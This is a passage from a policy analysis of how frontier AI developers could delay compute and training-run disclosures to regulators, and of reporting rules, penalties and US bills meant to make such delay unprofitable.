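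Waiting is also risky, because the rule may become stricter. Anthropic's proposal would lower the American threshold enough to cover the example run.

Lobbying for a weaker rule is lawful, and a company can do it while complying with the current one, so officials can ask to see what the company has prepared. A company that wants to comply but finds the template confusing will have a draft and a list of problems.

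### Questions, extensions and partial answers

A developer can delay disclosure by responding slowly to a regulator's requests. Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent years answering the European Commission's questions in a competition inquiry into its use of data. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the Commission sent more than 100 questions on 13 March 2019, and Meta answered in three stages, finishing 97 days later. Meta took 67 days to answer a second request with 83 questions, again in three stages.

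The judgment records no missed deadline in either exchange, and more than 100 questions about a company's business take time to answer. But the same pace would be far too slow for a training run. If the AI Office asked about the example run on its first day and the developer answered in three stages over 97 days, the last answer would arrive two months after the run ended. The order of the answers would then matter. A developer with nothing to gain from delay would send the compute and the dates first, since it already has both, and the descriptions of safety tests later.

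On 11 November 2019 the Commission went further and demanded internal documents containing certain search terms. Meta objected nine days later that the demand was unnecessary and disproportionate. The two sides exchanged proposals, and on 4 May 2020 the Commission replaced the demand with a narrower one, due on 15 June. Three days before that deadline, the Commission gave Meta another six weeks.

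A company can also delay disclosure by handing over too much. If a developer answers a broad request with 300,000 documents and officials need a minute for each, the reading will take 5,000 hours, or about 71 working days for ten people who do nothing else for seven hours a day. The one page with the compute figure may be among the last they open. Handing over everything is usually lawful, particularly if the regulator's request was broadly worded. An honest developer can show good faith with little effort by saying where the important pages are.

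The American rule proposed in 2024 would have allowed a similar delay. It would have given companies 14 days to correct each incomplete answer, so a company that answered incompletely twice could have stretched the first 30-day deadline to 58 days, plus the time officials needed to read each version.

Under the AI Act, the Commission sets the deadline for answering a formal request and can extend it. The Act does not provide for extending the two-week deadline for the first notice, so a developer that asks on day 13 what "publicly accessible" means must still file on day 14. It can give a provisional estimate and explain what it is unsure about. If it asks for three more weeks and offers no figure, officials have good reason to suspect that it wants to finish the run first.

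### Going to court

Meta sued on 15 July 2020, 12 days before its extended deadline, and asked the court to suspend the Commission's demand in the meantime. The Commission had threatened a penalty of up to €8 million for each day the answer was missing or incomplete, so Meta had a strong reason to go to court rather than miss the deadline.

| Date | Step | Days since the first demand for internal documents |
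|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2019 | The Commission demands internal documents | 0 |
| 4 May 2020 | It replaces the demand with a narrower one | 175 |
| 15 June 2020 | First deadline under the new demand, which the Commission extends | 217 |
| 15 July 2020 | Meta sues | 247 |
| 24 July 2020 | The court's president suspends the demand | 256 |
| 27 July 2020 | Extended deadline | 259 |
| 29 October 2020 | The president lifts the suspension for most documents | 353 |
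| 11 December 2020 | The Commission adopts a procedure for sensitive personal documents | 396 |
| 24 May 2023 | The General Court dismisses Meta's case | 1,290 |
| 26 February 2026 | An adviser to the higher court recommends dismissing the appeal | 2,299 |

The stay gave Meta 94 days beyond the extended deadline. At the maximum rate, the penalty for those days would have been €752 million. The discussions before the new demand took 175 days, nearly twice as long, though Meta wasn't responsible for all of that. The Commission announced on 22 January that it would issue a new decision and then took 103 days to do it.

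The remaining years of litigation gained Meta much less. In the EU, a lawsuit doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. After October 2020, the suspension in Meta's case covered only documents that had nothing to do with its business and contained sensitive personal data, and it was to end once the Commission had set up its procedure. CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat* reports that in a parallel case about Facebook Marketplace, the Commission finished its investigation and fined Meta €797.7 million in 2024 while Meta's challenge was still pending.

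Meta's complaint had some merit. Meta said that the search terms would turn up children's school reports and autopsy reports on employees' relatives. To address the privacy problem, the court's president required a "virtual data room", in which a few officials could examine such documents with Meta's lawyers present before adding any to the file. The Commission had proposed a similar arrangement in May, so the two sides might have agreed on it without a judge.

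Meta criticised some search terms as examples and asked the court to find the whole request excessive. The court refused and examined only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition* (2023) explains. The court also held that the Commission may ask for information that it can reasonably suppose will help establish an infringement. In a non-binding opinion on the appeal, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos likewise advised that the Commission doesn't have to prove the relevance of each document in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026).

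These rulings concern competition law, but the AI Office has a similar power to demand information, so courts would probably treat a developer's challenge the same way. The developer would have to specify which question it objected to and why. To get a stay, it would also have to show that answering would cause serious and irreparable harm before the court could decide the case, which is difficult for a one-page compute estimate that goes only to officials. But a developer may want only a short stay. The whole demand to Meta was suspended for 97 days, long enough to complete the example run twice and most of a third time.

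Eleven months of litigation in American courts have gained xAI no extra time to comply with California's AB 2013. The company sued the state on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and later asked for an injunction to block it. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 and has paused the case while xAI appeals. The appeals court heard the appeal on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports. No court has suspended the law, and xAI has posted a summary while it argues that the state can't require one.

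The appeals court seems unlikely to rule for xAI. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's position and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

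In October 2026, Britain's High Court rejected a similar challenge by Meta, TikTok and X, about eight months after the communications regulator Ofcom sent them demands for detailed data about how they moderate content. The companies had argued that the burden was unprecedented, according to The News International's *Meta, TikTok and X lose legal fight over UK online safety rules*.

Developers have a right to sue, and a regulator shouldn't treat a lawsuit as proof of bad faith. The timing of the suit is better evidence. xAI challenged a law signed in September 2024 only in the last week before it applied, although suing earlier, when a law is not yet in force, can face procedural obstacles. A developer that challenges one question while answering the others is more credible than one that withholds everything until the case is over.

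### Trade secrets

xAI's main complaint is that AB 2013 would force it to give away trade secrets. The law would "eviscerate" their protection, it argued in its request for an injunction, Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. Even a partial list of sources, in its view, could tell rivals which data to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague, that it takes property without compensation and that it violates the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech.

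California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, that they are meant to be general, and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. The last point hurt xAI at the first hearing. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the trade-secret claim was too general to justify an injunction and stresses that the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

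This is a real problem for training compute too. A rival that learns the example run took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and guesses from the model's speed that it has 200 billion active parameters, can calculate that the developer trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even an approximate figure harms a developer's competitive position.

Competitors learn nothing from a notice that stays inside the AI Office. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so a developer that claims secrecy can mark the relevant pages "confidential" and has little reason to withhold them. Officials can ask the developer to identify each secret line and say who would benefit from seeing it. A developer that is really worried about competitors can do this in an afternoon and send the rest unmarked.

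In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let an outside evaluator see information that it kept out of the published report. METR, which tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks there measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, with access to data about training compute. Anthropic could black out anything non-public in the report, and it removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's text, republished in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they relied on the missing material, but it complained that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. A regulator with the same access would have had the information it needed.

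### Keeping the model in-house or out of Europe

A developer that doesn't intend to sell a model in Europe may not have to notify the Commission, and it can change its mind after the training run. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model internal before the public knew about it. The news came out through a leak, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #162*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke a rule by keeping the model internal, and outsiders can't tell whether it had notified the AI Office, because the notices aren't public.

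Officials can test a claim that a model is only for research by looking for plans to sell it. Price lists, trials with European customers or a launch date in a budget would contradict the claim. So would a product for European customers that already depends on the model. A developer that has none of these when it starts training probably does not have to give notice yet, but it may have to on the day it decides to launch.

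A developer that launches in the United States first and in Europe six months later still has the duty if it intended the European launch from the beginning. Staying out of Europe altogether does remove the duty, but a large developer would soon lose more in sales than it gained by avoiding early notice. A developer that keeps a model in-house everywhere also loses sales, but it can use the model in the meantime to build the next one.

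### Where the difficulty is genuine

Companies have ordinary reasons to resist large requests for data. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023) describes authorities that ask for large amounts of electronic data, in specified formats and on short deadlines. Answering costs money, and a mistake can bring a penalty and bad publicity. A careful company may therefore take longer to answer, because it checks its figures before a lawyer signs them.

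Information also spreads after it reaches a government. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department was soon to collect the American reports on training runs. In the Meta case, the Commission used internal Facebook documents published by a British parliamentary committee to choose search terms for its own demand. A developer can reasonably expect that what it tells one authority will eventually reach others. This is a strong reason not to send detailed security plans by ordinary email, but a much weaker reason not to send a compute estimate, which would give a hacker little help in stealing the model.

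Overlapping reporting duties add to developers' work. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP may owe reports to the Commission, to California and, from January 2027, to New York. Their definitions differ, so the same team may have to calculate the run's compute and describe the run in several ways.

Such a burden can justify extra time for a full account of safety tests, but hardly for a one-page notice.

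## Reporting rules that make waiting unprofitable

A developer delays its report when it gains more from waiting than it expects to lose. Lawmakers can discourage this with larger fines. They can also write the rule so that developers gain less by waiting, officials notice missing reports sooner, or developers can't train or sell a model without reporting first.

### Starting the clock at the chip order

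If notice were due two weeks after a developer reserves its chips, the developer of the example run, which orders 20,000 chips eight weeks ahead, would have to file six weeks before training. Officials could ask questions before the rental begins. In the earlier case of the 90-day delay, the developer feared questions that would keep its chips idle for 52 days and cost it $50 million. If 42 of those days fell before the rental, only ten idle days would remain, at a cost of about $9.6 million. A $120 million fine would then deter the developer from withholding notice if it saw an 8% chance of paying, rather than the 42% needed in the earlier case.

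An order is also easier to date than an estimate, because a rental contract is dated and the other party has its own copy.

The drawback is that companies reserve chips for many purposes and sometimes cancel. A sensible rule would cover only orders large enough to pass the threshold and meant at least partly for training. It would also let a developer withdraw its notice in one line if plans changed. A company that owns its chips signs no rental contract, and it could backdate the nearest equivalent, its internal decision to assign the chips to a run. For such companies the law needs a second trigger, such as the first day of training, which the machines' logs record.

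### A short notice first

When a developer orders chips, it already knows the expected compute, the start date and the site, but it doesn't yet have test results. If a law requires everything in one document, the slowest part delays the rest, and a dispute over completeness, like Microsoft's, can delay it further. A better law would require one page immediately and the fuller report in stages.

Each stage needs its own deadline, because people who negotiate tend to settle at the last moment. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, reports four experiments in which pairs of participants negotiated anonymously by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Pairs that didn't agree within the time limit, which was between nine and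 twelve minutes, got nothing. Roughly 40% of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the last five seconds. Changing the prizes, or what the players knew about them, affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

Developers and officials do negotiate over parts of a full report, such as how much detail to give about security. If the same pattern holds there, a report due on day 35 of the example run will arrive on day 35. It would be better to require the security plan before training starts, the first test results around day 20, and the final results before staff begin to use the model. Officials who routinely grant extensions should expect developers to treat the extended date as the real deadline.

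Unlike the players, who lost everything automatically when time ran out, a developer that misses a legal deadline usually faces only a possible fine, so some reports will arrive after the deadline. Estimating compute also involves no bargaining, so there is no reason to allow much time for it.

### A second report from the compute provider

A cloud company can file its own notice whenever a customer orders enough chips to pass the threshold. The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A clerk can match the cloud company's notice with the developer's by customer, number of chips and dates. If there is no matching notice from the developer, officials know within days which developer to ask.

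The provider has little reason to stay silent for its customer. At the rental price assumed earlier, it earns about $34 million from the example run whether or not the developer reports. But it might fear losing the order to a competitor that doesn't report, so the duty to report has to apply to every provider.

This doesn't work for developers that own their data centres. They could instead file a "nil report", a quarterly statement that they have no reportable run under way or planned. The American rule proposed in 2024 required something like this for seven quarters, but only from companies that had already reported a run. If every owner of a large cluster had to file one, a company that wanted to hide a run would have to lie to officials in writing and risk prosecution.

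### Reading silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed in 1981 why a company's silence can reveal bad news. In their models, a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie. Buyers expect a seller with good news to share it, so they assume the worst about one that says nothing.

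Suppose ten developers have training runs with risk levels from 1 to 10, and officials scrutinise silent developers according to the average risk among them. If everyone is silent, the average is 5.5, so the developers at levels 1 to 5 would face less scrutiny if they proved their level. Once they do, the average among the rest is 8, so levels 6 and 7 disclose too. That raises the average to 9, and level 8 follows, then level 9. Only the riskiest developer has no reason to disclose, and officials can infer its level from its silence.

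For training runs this reasoning fails at the first step, because officials don't know which companies have a run to report, and a developer that hides a run looks the same as one that has none. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden whenever outsiders aren't sure that a company has any news. Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets, so a developer with a fairly safe run may prefer to be mistaken for a riskier one. And people aren't always suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) that participants in a laboratory experiment were too trusting of senders who withheld information.

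A law could let officials presume that a company carried out a reportable run if it controls enough chips to pass the threshold and has filed neither a notice nor a nil report. The run would be presumed to have started on the first day the chips were available. The company could disprove this with its logs. The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it has those logs and officials don't.

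In US trade cases, when a foreign exporter accused of selling below fair value doesn't cooperate with a request for information, the Commerce Department may already choose unfavourable figures from the evidence it has. The AI Act is milder but also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

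Presumptions can also be unfair, for example to a university with poor records that might be unable to show what its cluster did last spring. European human-rights law accepts presumptions within reasonable limits if the accused can rebut them, and in American criminal trials the prosecution must prove every element of the offence. A presumption is therefore suitable for fining large companies but not for imprisoning anyone.

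### Permission that depends on the notice

A permit rule prohibits the developer from starting until it has reported. The lightest version requires only a receipt number, which the regulator's system issues when the developer files its one page. The cloud company may not switch on the chips without that number. A developer that files late pays $960,000 a day for idle chips, and officials don't have to discover or prove a violation.

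Under a stricter version, officials decide whether the run may go ahead, so their delays can hold up the company. Lawmakers often respond by letting the company proceed if the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework of this kind, in which a government body must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release if it doesn't finish in time. If the agency has too few staff to meet the deadline, developers can release models without a completed evaluation. A developer could also make the agency miss the deadline by waiting until the last week to send its answers.

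Officials can abuse a power to refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives developers reason to fear that an administration would hold up a training run to win an argument about something else. Having a computer issue receipts automatically would prevent this. If lawmakers want officials to be able to refuse, they can require those officials to prove their case to a judge. This need not take long. The California court suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is about half the length of the example run.

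Requiring a permit to release a model can also make a developer give notice earlier, if the law sets a minimum time between notice and release. Suppose the developer of the example run plans to release its model on day 125, 90 days after training ends. If the minimum is 21 days, it can wait until day 104 to file and still release on schedule. If the minimum is 120 days, it must file by day 5, and each day it waits after that delays the release by a day. Each day of delay would cost the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in revenue about $11 million in European sales alone. The rule works even if regulators can't detect the run, because the developer has to report it in order to sell the model, but it has no effect on a model that the developer never sells.

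### The example run under four rules

Suppose, as before, that each day of silence is worth $1 million to the developer during the 35-day training run and $100,000 from then until release on day 125, for a total of $44 million. The developer must file notice on the day training starts. It estimates a 40% chance that officials will detect its chips at work and, if they do, a 50% chance that they can prove what the chips were doing. It therefore expects a 20% chance of paying a penalty if it never files, but it will certainly pay one if it files late.

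| Rule | Expected cost of silence until release | When the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of $120 million | $24 million | Not before release |
| Daily penalty of $1.5 million, counted from the deadline | $37.5 million | Not before release |
| Daily penalty of $2 million, counted from the deadline | $50 million | On time |
| Receipt needed to switch on the chips | $960,000 a day, and no run | Before training |
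| Fixed fine of $120 million with an adverse presumption | $48 million | On time |

With a 20% chance of paying the fixed $120 million fine, a developer expects to lose $24 million, which is less than the $44 million it gains by waiting. A daily penalty deters waiting once it exceeds about $1.8 million a day. With an adverse presumption, officials no longer have to prove that the chips were training, so the chance of paying rises to 40% and the expected fine to $48 million. That is only $4 million more than the gain from waiting, and a developer that thought it could invent a convincing explanation for its chips' activity would still stay silent.

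The receipt is the only rule in the table that doesn't depend on the size of the fine or the chance of detection, but it relies on the cloud company. A developer with its own data centre can start training without one. If officials then halted the run for three weeks, the developer would lose about $20 million in idle chips, which is an expected loss of $4 million if the chance of a halt is 20%. For such a developer, a permit without large fines is a weaker deterrent than the fixed fine, so lawmakers would need to combine the permit with the presumption.

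### Leniency for late and corrected reports

A developer that has missed the deadline by mistake should have a reason to file, but leniency can also encourage deliberate delay. Under the $2 million daily penalty, the developer in the example reports on time. Suppose officials now promise that a company that comes forward will be no more likely to pay than one that stays silent. Waiting then becomes profitable, because the developer can collect $35 million in benefits by the time the run ends on day 35 and then file with an expected penalty of $14 million.

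Under the $1.5 million penalty, the same promise of leniency leads the developer to file on day 35 instead of staying silent until day 125. Leniency therefore makes a strong rule less effective, even though it improves a weak one. A full waiver for the first week doesn't solve this problem, because developers would simply treat the deadline as one week later.

A discount works better than a waiver. Suppose a late developer pays $1.1 million a day if it comes forward, slightly more than it gained, and $2 million a day if officials catch it, so nobody profits from planning to be late. A developer that realises on day 35 that it forgot the notice would pay $38.5 million if it filed. If it stayed silent until release, it would expect to pay $50 million and gain another $9 million, for a net cost of $41 million. It therefore files. But officials don't know how much a developer gains from each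 day of delay, so they would have to guess at the right discount.

Competition law offers some evidence that such rules can work. In 1993 the US Justice Department guaranteed immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members hurry to confess because each fears that another will go first. A developer hiding a training run has no fellow cartel member to fear, but if its cloud provider must file a separate notice, the developer has a similar reason to report first.

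Reporting rules should treat corrections more leniently than late notices. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and later finds that the run will reach 1.1 × 10^25 should be able to correct the estimate without penalty. Otherwise its lawyers will advise it to keep its estimates vague and avoid checking them.

### Confidential handling and voluntary reports

Defenders of voluntary reporting argue that companies reveal more when no law threatens them, because a legal duty leads them to let lawyers control what they disclose. The best evidence for this comes from American aviation. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If they file within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The system has collected more than a million reports.

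But pilots file reports partly because doing so waives a penalty they could otherwise face. The reports also supplement rules that require airlines to report accidents. AI companies have volunteered valuable information, such as McCandlish's figures on training compute, but they chose when to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Amodei himself argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

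A law can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. A training run's compute, dates and site are matters of fact, and a company won't report them more candidly if disclosure is voluntary. But nobody outside the company knows about near misses or doubts about a safety test. For those, a regulator could copy the aviation system by keeping the reports confidential and promising not to use them as evidence for fines.

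### Penalties that grow during a lawsuit

If a daily penalty stops while a developer challenges the rule, the developer can sue on the first day and finish the training run while paying only legal fees. The law can instead let the penalty accrue during the case and require the developer to pay it all if it loses. At $2 million a day, a two-year case would add almost $1.5 billion.

Such a sum might deter a developer with a good case from suing. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not enforce its railway rates with penalties so heavy that companies would be afraid to challenge the rates in court. Stopping the penalty on the day the developer files its notice, even if it continues to argue that it never had to, would meet much of this objection, because the penalty would grow during the lawsuit only if the developer withheld the notice. If the developer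 claims that filing would cause the harm, a judge can read one page in private and decide within days.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Members of Congress and companies have proposed many federal AI rules since 2025, but few would make a developer report a training run before it starts.

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company counts as a developer as soon as it takes "steps to initiate a training run", which might well include ordering chips. But the bill sets no deadline for developers to first notify the department. They must supply information "on request", so the department would have to learn of a training run some other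 way.

The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum, which makes it the toughest in any of these bills for plain non-cooperation. The minimum penalty would deter a developer that gained $556,000 a day from a 90-day delay if it expected a 56% chance of having to pay. The bill also bans noncompliant developers from releasing their systems, though in-house use doesn't count as release.

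The department could demand training data, code and even the model's weights, and a leak of these would be much more serious than a leak of a compute estimate. At two bytes per parameter, the example run's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever stole that file would have the model. Officials could reduce this risk by testing the model on the developer's machines.

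Moving training abroad would not help a developer much. The bill covers anyone who develops a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and the AI Act likewise applies based on where a system is offered, not where it is trained. To escape the bill, a developer would have to give up American customers. Developers are more likely to relocate under a permit system with long delays, because the delays would leave expensive chips idle.

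### Other bills in Congress

Mills reports that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Under the bill, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would evaluate risks and set standards, enforced by daily penalties. The board would largely decide whether developers had to report a training run before starting it, and companies could lobby again when it wrote the standards.

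PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a separate Warner bill that would require developers to register frontier models and give their weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. In the example run, a 21-day minimum lets the developer disclose nothing for the first 104 days of a 125-day schedule. The fine would start at $100,000 for each day the model remains available, less than 1% of what the hypothetical developer would earn each day from its main model in Europe.

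The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on audits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that its requirements depend on a company's revenue and resources. A developer therefore couldn't avoid them by training just below a compute threshold. The government would license independent assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

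The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would require companies to get a federal charter before building advanced AI and give regulators unrestricted access to their technology, employees and sites, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A company could lose its charter, and individuals who violated the bill's ban on superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison. Regulators with unrestricted access would probably learn of a training run without a separate notice. But the bill would also pause the most advanced development until a new department had written its rules, so it would stop many of the runs that a reporting law is meant to reveal.

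The framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation covers how developers use AI to build new models, which compute figures don't show. DiMolfetta reported on the framework in late October, while Clayton's task force was working on its recommendations. The framework is a policy proposal, so Congress would have to pass a law before any deadline or penalty bound a developer.

### Anthropic's draft bill

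Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it, but a developer's plan to train a model would not trigger this deadline.

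Requiring a court order is a reasonable protection against officials who abuse their power, especially for a company that the government forced to take its best models offline in June. The high threshold for harm is harder to defend in a reporting law. A missing notice doesn't itself create an imminent risk, so officials could hardly ever use the power to block to get a company to file the notice.

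The draft also attracted accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. It would let evaluators register without a licence and take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Senator Hawley had already objected to companies having any role in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

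Regulatory capture is a greater danger when a rule requires judgement. A friendly evaluator can approve a weak safety test, but can't do much to help a developer whose notice never arrived. Large companies can also use demanding requirements to burden smaller rivals. The 2024 American proposal required about 333 hours of work a year per company, which was too little to serve that purpose, but full audits might require enough.

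### Amodei's call for assessments before training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before general release. The authorities could block training, internal use or release under clear procedures. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

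This is the closest of the proposals to a duty to report before training, and unlike most of them it covers models that never reach the market. But a developer that keeps the assessment in its own files discloses nothing, so a law based on this proposal would have to say who receives the assessment and how long before training. Officials would have 35 days until the end of the example run if the developer submitted the assessment on the first day, and 91 days if it submitted a short version when it ordered the chips.

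The waiting period could also encourage early reporting if it began when the regulator received the training report instead of when training ended. Developers that wanted to use a new model soon would then have a reason to file promptly. Anthropic plans to test a shorter wait of 14 days itself.

Companies can more easily satisfy a risk assessment requirement on paper than a compute notice requirement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk assessment that a determined company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. There can be honest reasons to have both, but a regulator who received only the first would know less about how the company makes decisions. Amodei's principles also include having evaluators inside the company, who could compare the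 two frameworks.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so companies would continue as before "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams (2026). This is a serious objection to approving runs based on an assessment, but it has less force against requiring the notice, which approves nothing and gives critics the chance to object while a run can still be stopped.

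Bullock agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for its proposals, since the only federal bill the company had promoted was its own October draft. Amodei says he will make such legislation one of his top priorities.

| Proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty or sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developing a system above 10^26 operations | Information on request | At least $1 million a day; no release | Introduced September 2025 |
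| Schatz–Warner bill | Standards of a new AI Safety Board | For the board's standards | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced September 2026 |
| Warner's separate bill | Planned release of a frontier model | 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day while available | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Company's revenue and resources | Audits and assessments | Suspension; civil or criminal penalties | Introduced July 2026 |
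| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Use of AI to develop new models | Needs legislation | Needs legislation | Policy proposal |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator finds an imminent risk | 72 hours | Court order blocking the model | Under revision |
| Amodei's principles | Start of training, internal use or release | At each of those points | Authorities could block training or use | Essay of 30 November |

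The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Commerce Committee, which Senator Maria Cantwell may lead when the new Congress meets in January. In October she published a framework that would make developers disclose material safety risks and undergo independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under these requirements, officials might not learn of a training run until it had finished, unless the committee also required earlier notice.
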